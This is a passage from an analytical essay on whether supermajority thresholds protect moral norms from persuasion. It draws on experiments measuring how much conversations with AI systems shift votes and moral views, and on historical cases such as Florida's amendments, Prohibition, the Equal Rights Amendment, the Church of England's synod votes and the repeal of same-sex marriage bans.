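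Heese and Lauermann show that the same messages work under a supermajority rule, and that the persuader doesn't need to know the threshold. Under a 60 percent rule, the method works only if fewer than 40 percent of voters would oppose the norm whatever the evidence, and fewer than 60 percent would support it whatever the evidence. If committed opponents make up more than 40 percent, no evidence can get the norm adopted, however sound it is.

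The theorem is poor evidence about what real campaigns achieve. The same messages also allow an equilibrium in which the electorate chooses as it would with full information, and the theorem does not establish which of the two will occur. Few voters reason as elaborately as the theorem assumes, although Heese and Lauermann find that the method still works when a large share of them simply vote for what seems right. Their proof does show that a higher threshold is not guaranteed to force persuaders to inform voters better. Experiments are needed to measure how much private messages written by AI systems change votes in practice.

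### Persuaders on both sides

In the large electorate described above, a supporter working alone under a 60 percent rule would announce only that a norm's quality is above 0.2. Suppose its true quality is 0.3. Voters who hear the announcement expect the quality to be 0.6 on average, and the norm passes. An opponent who can run her own test would publish the exact figure, and the norm would lose.

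Sun and colleagues analyze such contests when persuaders choose their tests at the same time and all results are public. They find that whenever two persuaders want to push voters' beliefs in opposite directions, one of them gains by revealing more, until nothing about the disputed range remains hidden. If one side always wants the norm and the other never does, voters in a large electorate learn everything.

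Competition of this kind removes the informational case for a high threshold. If voters learn the exact quality of the norm under any rule, a higher threshold cannot draw out better evidence and only changes which norms pass. If voters' bars are spread evenly from 0 to 1, norms with a quality above 0.5 pass under simple majority rule, while only those above 0.6 pass under a 60 percent rule. The norms in between fail under the 60 percent rule even though more than half of the fully informed voters want them. Sun and colleagues show that, even with full information, simple majority rule can serve voters as a whole badly when the deciding voter's bar is very different from the average voter's, for instance because a minority would suffer far more from the norm than the majority would gain.

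The result also depends on both sides being able to run whatever tests they like and reach every voter. If one campaign can't afford research, or voters never hear from it, the other is effectively a lone persuader. The threshold then matters again, and whether it helps depends on which side has the money. In a vote on sow housing, the richer side may well be the farms that use crates, in which case a 60 percent rule would make it easier for them to keep the crates with selective evidence.

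## How far AI persuasion can move a vote

To lift a norm from 50 to 60 percent of the vote, a persuader must win over one voter in ten. A 60 percent threshold will not stop a campaign that can easily do that with AI. If the campaign can move only a point or two, the threshold will mostly block norms that a majority wanted anyway. Since 2025, several large experiments have measured how far people change their minds after talking with an AI system, and simple arithmetic can turn the results into rough estimates of votes.

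### What a conversation with an AI changes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. In the treatment group, one of 19 language models argued for an assigned position. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

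The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, and it moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's position compared with the control group. People who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points overall, and 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Reading a 200-word AI-written message moved people about 7 points, compared with 10 for a conversation with the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later.

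In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments. A few months later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems did better than skilled people. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, the AI systems beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, and the researchers had paid them to prepare.

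Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a debater's speed and length, the systems made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

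This supports the worry that a convincing argument may be weak evidence for its conclusion. It doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than truths, since telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. David Rand, a senior researcher on that study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims can also mislead by omission. A community that checked every fact in a campaign would still be exposed to selective evidence.

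Most of the effect fades within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the 2026 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. If a norm needed two majority votes a year apart, a single round of conversations before the first vote would therefore have little effect on the second. The persuader could hold another round, but these experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

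### Candidates, ballot measures and policies

Before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) reports that these conversations changed people's preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the conversations moved Harris voters towards Trump and Trump voters towards Harris.

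The journal's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, also discusses an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Of these tests, this experiment most resembles a referendum on a moral norm. According to a summary of the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website, the conversations shifted preferences and voting intentions in all four settings, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

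*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives the figures that are easiest to convert into votes, because it reports how many people supported a policy as well as how strongly they felt. The researchers tested four AI models on 12,988 participants in August 2025. When the models argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, the share in favor rose by 20.3 points relative to a group that watched an unrelated video. A short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. When the models argued against a $15 minimum wage, opposition rose by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for a campaign advertisement from an earlier study. The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the conversations typically ran to seven turns, so the models' larger effect may be partly due to the longer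 time people spent with them.

In a second experiment that November, with 6,157 people, the AI always argued against the participant's existing view. On average across four models, it led about 21 percent of a policy's opponents to support the policy and about 10 percent of its supporters to oppose it, beyond the changes in the placebo group. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversations. They found no overall benefit from telling models to use facts and evidence, which had worked best in the 2025 experiments, so it remains unclear why these systems persuade.

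### Moral views in particular

People might hold moral convictions more firmly than views on the minimum wage. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two chatbots built on GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would do good overall. The other argued from utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their effect on everyone's welfare.

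Lyu and colleagues measured participants' own inclinations with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them, the act does enough good that a utilitarian would accept it but a deontologist would not. In the other ten, it does too little good, and both would reject it. Someone who rejects the act in all 20 looks deontological, while someone who rejects it only in the second ten looks utilitarian. Comparing a person's answers to the two sets gives a separate score for each inclination.

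In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before answering again, and two weeks after that they answered alone once more.

| Chatbot | Inclination it argued for | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

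Each chatbot moved the inclination it argued for by about one standard deviation of the participants' starting scores, a large effect. After two weeks, 72 percent of the deontological shift and 81 percent of the utilitarian shift remained. Neither chatbot significantly changed the other inclination.

A campaign may have less effect than this, for two reasons. Participants exchanged an average of 49 messages with their chatbot, far more than in the political experiments. The follow-up also used the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed two weeks earlier. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting shift as a sign that people had absorbed the principles, but some participants may have just remembered their earlier decisions. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have helped separate these explanations.

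In a second study, Lyu and colleagues tested whether such shifts affect votes. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies and rated how likely they were to vote for each, from 1 to 7. Some of them had not talked with a chatbot. The researchers estimate that the deontological chatbot lowered participants' willingness to vote for each policy by strengthening their deontological inclination. The drop was 0.5 points for abortion rights, 0.3 for the death penalty and 0.24 for assisted dying. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind.

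These figures cover only one way the chatbot could have influenced votes. The deontological chatbot also weakened participants' utilitarian inclination, for example, so the total effect on support could be larger or smaller. The figures also rest on the assumption that nothing else explains why people with stronger deontological inclinations disliked the policies.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules would rather leave existing policies in place than share responsibility for new ones. If so, a persuader could help defend an old norm without mentioning it. But many of the policies in the study involved killing, coercion or torture, and participants may have objected to those things rather than to change. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about repeal. Someone who objects to killing should vote to abolish an existing death penalty,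 whereas someone who avoids responsibility for change should hesitate.

### Whether AI influence resembles deliberation

A community would have less reason to resist AI persuasion if the persuasion led people to the views they would reach by careful discussion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared AI persuasion with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and debates in small groups, and is surveyed before and after. The study took 65 proposals from four such polls in the United States and had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and a control group talked about travel.

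The proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The control group showed no such pattern. But deliberation also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same. This matters for a 60 percent rule because a norm often needs votes from more than one camp to reach 60 percent.

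The result is reassuring about AI models used as discussion partners, as they were in the study by Hewitt and colleagues, but it is little evidence about a campaign's chatbot. In the experiments on the American election, one chatbot moved people towards Trump and another towards Harris, and careful deliberation could not have favored both. The direction of influence depends on the chatbot's instructions. The result also comes from proposals on taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules and chatbots, so it does not show whether AI conversations would track deliberation on abortion or assisted dying.

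### From points on a scale to votes

A shift of nine points on a scale of agreement does not mean that nine percent of voters change sides. Suppose that 50 of 100 voters support a norm and 50 oppose it, and that people vote for it if their agreement is above 50. A campaign that raises average agreement by nine points could have very different results:

| Where the opponents start | Who moves | Votes gained |
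|---|---|---|
| All at 30 | Everyone, by 9 points | 0 |
| Half at 45, half at 15 | Everyone, by 9 points | 25 |
| All at 30 | 20 opponents, by 45 points each | 20 |

The last pattern may be fairly realistic. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues asked participants for their opinion after each message from an AI. Of the 84 people whose changes they sorted into groups, 44 moved by an average of about 4 points out of 100, and the other 40 moved by an average of about 44 points. The sample is small, but it suggests that the average shift can be far from how much almost anyone moved.

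It is safer to start from the share of opponents who change sides. Suppose that a norm has 50 percent support and that a campaign talks only with opponents who will vote. The gain is then the share of voters who oppose the norm, times the share of opponents who take part, times the share of those who are still converted on voting day. The 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues puts the last figure at about 21 percent immediately after a conversation. If conversions fade as quickly as attitudes did in the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 8 percent would remain after a month and 3 percent after five to ten months. The shares of opponents who take part are invented:

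| When the conversations take place | Opponents who take part | Still converted on voting day | Gain in the overall vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to ten months before the vote | 5 percent | 3 percent | less than 0.1 points |
| A month before | 20 percent | 8 percent | 0.8 points |
| The day before | 20 percent | 21 percent | 2.1 points |
| The day before | 50 percent | 21 percent | 5.3 points |
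| The day before | 100 percent | 21 percent | 10.5 points |

At this rate, the campaign would have to talk with about 95 percent of its opponents just before the vote to raise its support from 50 to 60 percent. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. The 48 percent figure probably overstates the AI systems' own effect, because some people may have switched even after a conversation about something else, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not say how many. Even at that rate, the campaign would need to reach 42 percent of opponents just before the vote.

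Florida's abortion amendment needed a much smaller push. Its supporters were about 300,000 converts short of 60 percent. If about one opponent in five had changed sides after a conversation, supporters would have needed to talk to about 1.4 million people, almost a third of those who voted no. At 14 minutes each, the median in the 2026 experiments on attitudes, the conversations would have taken more than 300,000 hours. A campaign could hardly find enough canvassers for this, but AI systems could hold the conversations at the same time. It would be harder to get 1.4 million of these voters to spend 14 minutes with a chatbot that disagrees with them. The experiments paid their participants, and voters may hold firmer views on abortion than on college tuition.

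For these reasons, the lower rows of the table look out of reach for an ordinary campaign. They would be easier to reach for a company whose AI system people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. If such a system leaned slightly towards one side whenever a moral question came up, it could reach far more voters than a campaign could, and do so repeatedly. We can learn little about the effect of that from the experiments with a single conversation.

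A shift of one or two points still decides close votes under any threshold. Under simple majority rule, a campaign that adds two points can pass a norm that would otherwise have received 49 percent. Under a 60 percent rule, it can pass one that would have received 59 percent, and an opposing campaign that removes two points can defeat one that would have received 61 percent.

The size of the effect also matters for the earlier model, in which a campaign converts 20 percent of its opponents and a 60 percent rule stops only the wrong norm. The experiments had a similar conversion rate, but the model applies it to every opponent. If only a fifth of opponents talk with the AI, the campaign converts about 4 percent of them. The right norm then gets 57 percent of the vote and the wrong one 47, so a simple majority rule adopts only the right norm, while the 60 percent rule blocks both.

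### Which side gains

If AI systems persuaded people to accept new norms more easily than to keep old ones, a community would have a reason to favor the old ones. The November 2025 experiment does not establish that they do. The AI converted twice as many people when it argued for a policy as when it argued against one, but Chen and colleagues did not assign these positions at random. People who already opposed a policy heard arguments for it, and people who supported it heard arguments against it, so one group may have been easier to persuade. On both issues, arguing for the policy also meant arguing for the more liberal position. The difference may have more to do with liberal arguments, or with the kind of conservatives who join online surveys, than with whether the AI argued for change.

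Even if the difference is real, it supports only a modest threshold. In the earlier model, with conversion rates of 21 and 10 percent, the threshold midway between the right norm and the wrong one is 55.5 percent if both sides talk with all their opponents, and about 51 percent if each side talks with a fifth of them.

The economist Thomas Stratmann found in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006) that television advertising in favor of California ballot measures worked at least as well as advertising against them. Older studies of American ballot measures had tended to find that money spent against a measure reduced its vote, while money spent in favor did little. But supporters may spend most when their measure is in trouble, which would make their spending look ineffective. Stratmann tried to get around this problem by comparing votes on the same measures in areas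 with different amounts of television advertising.

Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton reported stronger evidence in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (2015). During Oregon's 2008 election, a political committee sent mail about several ballot measures to randomly chosen precincts. The mail won votes for measures the committee supported and against measures it opposed, and the results suggest that two measures would have passed without it. Neither study gives much reason to think that persuasion works mainly for change or mainly for the default.

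If AI persuades about equally well in both directions, the side with better access to it gains. Hackenburg and colleagues note that well-funded campaigns may get the most capable systems first, but that cheap systems could also help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. In the 2025 experiments, extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. In a dispute over sow housing, animal welfare groups that cannot afford television advertising might therefore gain more from AI than the farms do. If both sides depend on the same few companies, those companies could favor one side by deciding which positions their systems will argue for.

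The effects of two campaigns with equally good systems might largely cancel out, as in the earlier model when both sides campaign. The main comparisons in these experiments do not test this, because each participant talked with only one persuader. A voter who hears from chatbots on both sides might become better informed, follow whichever spoke last, or give up on the question and vote for the norm she knows. Giving up would help the default even if the two systems were equally persuasive.

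These experiments also don't show how a campaign's use of AI affects an official vote count. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, so researchers could study this as Rogers and Middleton studied mail. A campaign on assisted dying could offer conversations in randomly chosen precincts, and researchers could compare the vote counts there with those in other precincts. That would measure how many voters take part and how many change their vote.

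## What high thresholds have blocked and let through

Florida's 60 percent rule let voters write a ban on same-sex marriage into the state constitution in 2008 and stopped them from adding a right to abortion in 2024. Someone who supports both same-sex marriage and abortion rights would say the rule failed both times, while someone who opposes both would say it worked. Two cases are too few to show whether high thresholds filter out bad norms. A wider range of votes helps, including some held under simple majority rule, where we can work out what a higher threshold would have changed.

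### Marriage, marijuana and greyhounds

Florida's voters have decided several other moral questions since the 60 percent rule took effect:

| Proposed amendment | Year | In favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on same-sex marriage | 2008 | 62 percent | Passed |
| Medical marijuana | 2014 | 58 percent | Failed |
| Medical marijuana, revised | 2016 | 71 percent | Passed |
| Voting rights after a felony sentence | 2018 | 65 percent | Passed |
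| Ban on greyhound racing | 2018 | 69 percent | Passed |
| Right to abortion | 2024 | 57 percent | Failed |

The supermajority rule has clearly not stopped Florida's norms from changing. The greyhound ban and the restoration of voting rights both overturned old practices, and neither benefited a powerful group. The marijuana votes are the strongest evidence in the threshold's favor. After the first proposal failed, its sponsors rewrote it to answer some of the objections, and two years later it passed with a much larger share of the vote. But patients who needed the drug in 2014 had to wait those two years, and part of the gain may have come from the larger turnout of a presidential election.

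Proposition 8, California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage, would have failed under a 60 percent rule. But in March 2000, Proposition 22 had banned same-sex marriage with 61 percent of the vote. It was an ordinary law, so the state supreme court could strike it down eight years later. If its sponsors had proposed the same ban as a constitutional amendment and won the same vote, it would have cleared a 60 percent threshold. Repealing it would then have required 60 percent, which supporters of same-sex marriage did not have in 2008. Voters repealed Proposition 8 in 2024 with about 63 percent.

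### Prohibition and the Equal Rights Amendment

An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs approval from two thirds of each house of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Prohibition, the national ban on making and selling alcoholic drink, met both requirements. The House of Representatives approved it in December 1917 by 282 votes to 128, and ratification took only 13 months. Eventually 46 of the 48 states ratified it.

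The Anti-Saloon League, one of the most effective pressure groups in American history, led the campaign for the amendment. It printed enormous quantities of literature, but it could succeed without persuading most people. It backed candidates of either party who promised to vote dry, and a disciplined bloc of dry voters could decide a close election. The constitutional thresholds count legislators and states, and no national referendum was ever held to find out whether three quarters of Americans, or even half, wanted Prohibition.

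Senator Morris Sheppard, who had sponsored the Eighteenth Amendment, said in 1930 that Prohibition had as much chance of repeal as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and the states ratified it that December through specially elected conventions, because reformers did not trust the state legislatures. Nearly three quarters of voters in the delegate elections chose candidates who favored repeal. The Depression had made taxes on alcohol more attractive and the cost of enforcement harder to accept. Repeal is consistent with Gilbert's model of entrenchment, in which a large and sudden change of opinion can move even a heavily entrenched law in a single step.

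The repeal of Prohibition is weaker evidence that the policy was a mistake than it may seem. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its level before Prohibition, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent. Someone who thinks that alcohol ruins many lives could regret the repeal because of those figures. Prohibition does show that a well-organized campaign can meet a very high threshold, and that meeting it does not guarantee lasting support.

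The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have forbidden the federal government and the states to deny equal rights because of sex, also had strong support at first. The House approved it in 1971 by 354 votes to 24, and the Senate in 1972 by 84 to 8. Thirty states had ratified it by the end of 1973. Only five more did so before the extended deadline passed in June 1982, leaving it three short of the 38 required. According to Schwartzberg, three more votes in the Nevada senate, two in North Carolina's and two in Florida's would have secured ratification.

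Thirty-five of the 50 states, or 70 percent, ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, so it would have passed if ratification had required two thirds of the states. Most of the public also supported it. In her history of the campaign, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge found that support averaged 57 percent across surveys and opposition 32 percent.

Opponents of the Equal Rights Amendment needed to hold only 13 states to block it, so they did not have to persuade the country as a whole. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, began organizing against the amendment in 1972. She argued that it would send women into combat and weaken their claim to support from their husbands, and her volunteers concentrated on the legislatures still undecided. Her campaign fits the concern raised by models of persuasion that a high threshold makes the status quo easier to defend. The same ten years also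 fit the argument supporters of the threshold can make, that the slow procedure exposed doubts the first rush had hidden, since five of the states that ratified later voted to withdraw.

The defeat of the Equal Rights Amendment mattered less than either side expected, because from the 1970s on the Supreme Court read the existing guarantee of equal protection to forbid most legal discrimination by sex. Schwartzberg told Bullock and Long that the difficulty of amending the Constitution moves such decisions from the people and their representatives to judges, who are less accountable by design. A high threshold can therefore let nine judges decide moral changes that it was meant to reserve for broad agreement.

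### Women bishops in the Church of England

The General Synod, the Church of England's legislature, votes on major changes in three houses, and legislation to allow women to become bishops needed two thirds of those voting in each. It failed in November 2012 and passed in July 2014:

| House | 2012, for and against | Share in favor | 2014, for and against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishops | 44–3 | 94 percent | 37–2 | 95 percent |
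| Clergy | 148–45 | 77 percent | 162–25 | 87 percent |
| Laity | 132–74 | 64 percent | 152–45 | 77 percent |

In 2012, legislation to allow women bishops failed in the Church of England's General Synod, although 73 percent of all those voting were in favor and 42 of the 44 dioceses had already backed it. It needed two thirds of the votes in each of the Synod's three houses and fell six votes short among the laity. With 206 lay members voting, 69 lay opponents, about 15 percent of everyone who voted, were enough to block it. Requiring two thirds in each house is therefore much stricter than requiring two thirds of the whole Synod.

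Some of the lay members who voted no in 2012 did not oppose women bishops but thought the legislation offered too little to parishes that could not accept a woman's authority. The Church then spent 20 months negotiating new terms, which included principles that both sides accepted and an independent official to hear complaints. Support among the laity rose by 13 percentage points. This is one of the best cases for the claim that high thresholds build consensus, because supporters would have had little reason to offer new terms if a simple majority had been enough.

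The case is unusual, though, because nearly everyone in the Synod wanted to stay in the same church as their opponents, and the dispute could be settled by letting parishes follow different practices. A comparable settlement over abortion is hard to imagine. The threshold also barely slowed an earlier and arguably larger change, the ordination of women as priests, which won 169 to 82 among the laity in 1992 and would have failed if two supporters had changed sides.

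Same-sex blessings have tested the two-thirds rule again. The bishops first avoided it by commending prayers for same-sex couples that clergy could use within regular services from December 2023. In July 2024 the Synod voted to move towards separate services of blessing. The motion needed only a simple majority in each house, and it passed by 22 to 12 among the bishops, 99 to 88 among the clergy and 95 to 91 among the laity. In October 2025 the bishops decided that separate services would need the full procedure for approving new forms of worship, which requires two thirds in each house. On the 2024 figures, supporters would have to win over another 26 clergy and 29 lay members.

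Same-sex couples in the Church of England can receive a blessing at an ordinary Sunday service, which reformers secured without a vote at the higher threshold. A separate service for them would need that higher level of agreement, which the Synod is nowhere near reaching. Opponents who rely on a threshold can expect reformers to pursue the parts of a change that need fewer votes.

### What happened to the marriage bans

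Between 1998 and 2012, voters in 30 American states added bans on same-sex marriage to their constitutions. Most of those states let voters amend the constitution by simple majority, but the bans won at least 60 percent of the vote in 22 of the 30 states and at least two thirds in 16. A 60 percent requirement in every state would have blocked only eight bans. It would still have let through the bans with the most support, which were in Mississippi (86 percent), Tennessee and Alabama (81 percent each).

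A mandatory delay would not have done much better than a high threshold. Nevada requires citizens' amendments to win at two general elections in a row, and its ban on same-sex marriage won 70 percent in 2000 and 67 percent in 2002. Voters' conviction was settled, and two years to reconsider made little difference.

Opinion then changed within about a decade, and the bans stayed where they were. Federal courts struck many of them down from 2013 on, and in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) the Supreme Court made same-sex marriage legal in every state. Nobody had yet repealed a state's constitutional ban by popular vote. Since then, voters in four states have done so:

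| State | Ban adopted with | Repeal adopted with | A 60 percent rule would have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 67 percent (2002) | 62 percent (2020) | Neither |
| Colorado | 55 percent (2006) | 64 percent (2024) | The ban |
| California | 52 percent (2008) | 63 percent (2024) | The ban |
| Virginia | 57 percent (2006) | 57 percent (2026) | Both |

A 60 percent rule would have blocked three of the bans in this table and only one of the repeals, which gives its defenders some support. But the table includes only the states where opinion moved far enough for repeal to succeed. In most of the other 26, a ban is still in the constitution.

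Virginia voters adopted a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage with 57 percent of the vote, according to WSLS's *Virginia voters to decide fate of same-sex marriage ban in state constitution* (2026), and repealed it on November 3 with the same percentage, according to Metro Weekly's *Virginia Voters Repeal Ban on Same-Sex Marriage* (2026). A 60 percent threshold in force throughout would have kept the ban from passing. If Virginia had instead raised its threshold to 60 percent between the two votes, as Florida raised its own in 2006, the ban would have survived even though 57 percent of voters chose to repeal it.

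Even under simple majority rule, the repeal took years. Both chambers of Virginia's legislature must pass an amendment in identical words, once before and once after a lower-house election, before it goes to the voters. Metro Weekly reports that after 2015 Republican legislators would not let any repeal out of committee. A handful of committee members could thus block repeal without a supermajority rule, as minorities elsewhere do with one. A pastor has also sued to overturn the result, claiming that the repeal's supporters broke the procedural rules.

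The old ban on same-sex marriage had no legal force after 2014, but according to WSLS, the repeal campaign worried that it would come back into effect at once if the Supreme Court overturned *Obergefell*. A 2022 federal law would still require each state to recognize same-sex marriages from other states, but not to perform them. Florida's ban is also still in place, and repealing it would take 60 percent of the vote.

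Colorado has a rule that would suit people who worry about persuasion but dislike entrenchment. Since 2016, adding to its constitution has required 55 percent of the vote, while a measure that only deletes text needs a simple majority. The 2024 repeal won easily and would have met the higher threshold, but 53 percent would have been enough.

### How many years a threshold adds

If support for a norm grows steadily, a threshold turns into a waiting time. Gallup, the polling company, has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognize same-sex marriages, and 27 percent agreed in the first survey. The later readings allow a rough estimate of the delay:

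| Level of support | First reading at or above it | Year from which readings stayed there |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2011 | 2012 |
| 60 percent | 2015 | 2016 |
| Two thirds | 2018 | 2020 |

On either count, a community that followed these polls would have acted four years later under a 60 percent rule than under a simple majority rule. A two-thirds rule would have added seven or eight years.

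The estimate treats a poll as if it were a vote. Gallup found 68 percent support nationwide in 2025, but Virginia, a fairly liberal state, passed repeal with 57 percent of the vote the following year. If a national referendum also ran 11 points behind the poll, a simple majority would need a Gallup reading of about 61 percent, which came in 2016. A 60 percent vote would need a reading of 71, which came in 2022 and 2023, before support slipped. The delay would be about six years, and a community that didn't vote in those two years might still be waiting for repeal. One state's vote is weak evidence for the size of the gap, but it is plausible that a vote would trail the poll, because midterm voters are older than the people Gallup calls.

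Marriage is also close to the best case for a high threshold, since few moral opinions have changed so fast. Gaining ten points takes four years at 2.5 points a year and ten years at one point a year. If support levels off at 57 percent, it never reaches 60. South Dakota may be an example. Its voters expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, with 56.2 percent of the vote in 2022, according to Georgetown CCF's *Missouri voters reject attempts to limit ballot measures* (2026). Four years later the legislature asked them to let the expansion lapse if federal funding for it fell, and almost 56 percent voted no. The two questions were different, but the results suggest a steady majority that a 60 percent rule would have kept from expanding Medicaid.

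A delay of four or six years may last the rest of their lives together for a couple in their seventies who want to marry, but it may also give a community the time it needs to recognize a new norm as a fad.

### Proposals that never reach a vote

Blocked reforms tend to be better remembered than blocked mistakes, because the reforms' campaigners write books about them. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 236 to 187 for a constitutional amendment to ban same-sex marriage throughout the United States, short of the two thirds it needed. The month before, the Senate had voted 49 to 48 to move its own version towards a decision, 11 votes short of the 60 required. Few people now cite this as a success for supermajority rules, but if Congress and the states had been able to amend the Constitution by simple majorities, the states that later allowed same-sex marriage might have had no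 power to do so.

Other proposals never come to a vote. Schwartzberg told Bullock and Long that plenty of bad legislation has probably never reached the floor of Congress because its supporters knew it would fail. She was sure that high thresholds had blocked some amendments she would have been very sorry to see adopted and some she wanted, including the Equal Rights Amendment.

Good proposals disappear in the same way. In the Senate, a minority can filibuster, which means preventing a decision by refusing to end debate. Schwartzberg calls the filibuster's use against civil rights legislation shameful. The House passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940. Southern senators kept all three from a final vote, so a tally of votes won and lost in the Senate would leave them out. Congress did not make lynching a federal hate crime until 2022.

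Hindsight also complicates how we judge these cases. Those who call the marriage bans a mistake do so partly because opinion has since moved against them, under much the same influences (argument, television, acquaintance with gay couples) that a cautious community might have wanted to resist. Someone who still thinks the bans were right would read the history as a successful campaign of persuasion that high thresholds failed to stop. Both can learn from the cases how thresholds behave, but not which norms deserved to pass.

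### Voters reject higher thresholds in 2026

In 2026, legislators in several states asked voters to make it harder for voters to change the law. The results below are unofficial:

| State | Proposed rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri (August) | Citizens' amendments need a majority in each of eight congressional districts | Defeated, about 80 percent against |
| North Dakota | All constitutional amendments need 60 percent | Defeated |
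| South Dakota | All constitutional amendments need 60 percent | Defeated, nearly 58 percent against |
| Utah | Citizens' initiatives that raise taxes need 60 percent | Defeated, about 62 percent against |
| California | Citizens' initiatives for local special taxes need two thirds | Behind in early counts, about 55 percent against |

The South Dakota figure comes from KOTA Radio's *Statewide Amendment Results* (2026), and the Utah figure comes from FOX 13 News' *Utah voters oppose Amendment B, while Amendment A appears to pass*. Black Book Market Research's *Midterm 2026 Healthcare Ballot Results and Impacts Across 13 States* (2026), a company press release, gives California's count as of the day after the election.

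Missouri's proposal was the strictest. If turnout had been the same in all eight districts, half the voters in one district, about 6 percent of the state's voters, could have blocked any citizen-proposed amendment. KBIA's *Missouri voters reject Amendment 4* (2026) notes that amendments proposed by the legislature would still have needed only a simple majority. Supporters said the change would give rural voters a stronger voice. According to *By 60-Point Margin, Missouri Voters Reject GOP Push*, from the left-leaning outlet Common Dreams, the abortion-rights amendment that Missourians passed in 2024 prompted the proposal.

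The legislature could also repeal ordinary laws that voters had passed. According to KBIA, almost 58 percent of Missourians approved paid sick leave as an ordinary law in 2024, and the legislature repealed it the next year. This helps explain why campaigners put so many policies into constitutions. Where legislators can repeal a citizens' law with a simple majority, raising the threshold for amendments leaves citizens with no reliable way to adopt a norm their representatives dislike.

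Utah's proposal grew out of a similar dispute. KPCW's *Utah voters reject Amendment B* (2026) reports that opponents saw it as a response to a 2018 initiative against partisan election districts. Its backers included Republican legislators, the state party and the Utah Taxpayers Association. Keller, in *Utah voters rejected Amendment B*, quotes the amendment's Senate sponsor, Lincoln Fillmore, questioning whether 50.1 percent of people should be able to raise taxes on the other 49.9. His objection matches Buchanan and Tullock's worry about costs imposed on the outvoted. But the amendment would have restricted only voters, since the legislature could still have raised taxes by simple majority.

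The rules proposed in the two Dakotas were fairer, since they would have covered the legislature's own proposals too. The argument there was mostly about persuasion. North Dakota's governor, Kelly Armstrong, complained that out-of-state organizations had plenty of money to spend on any initiative they liked. In South Dakota, the blogger Dave Roetman gave the best example on that side. In *Blast from the Past*, Roetman (2026) writes that one Californian billionaire put about $2.1 million into Marsy's Law, a 2016 amendment on crime victims' rights, which passed with 59.61 percent of the vote. Within two years the legislature had to ask voters to correct it, and almost 80 percent approved the correction.

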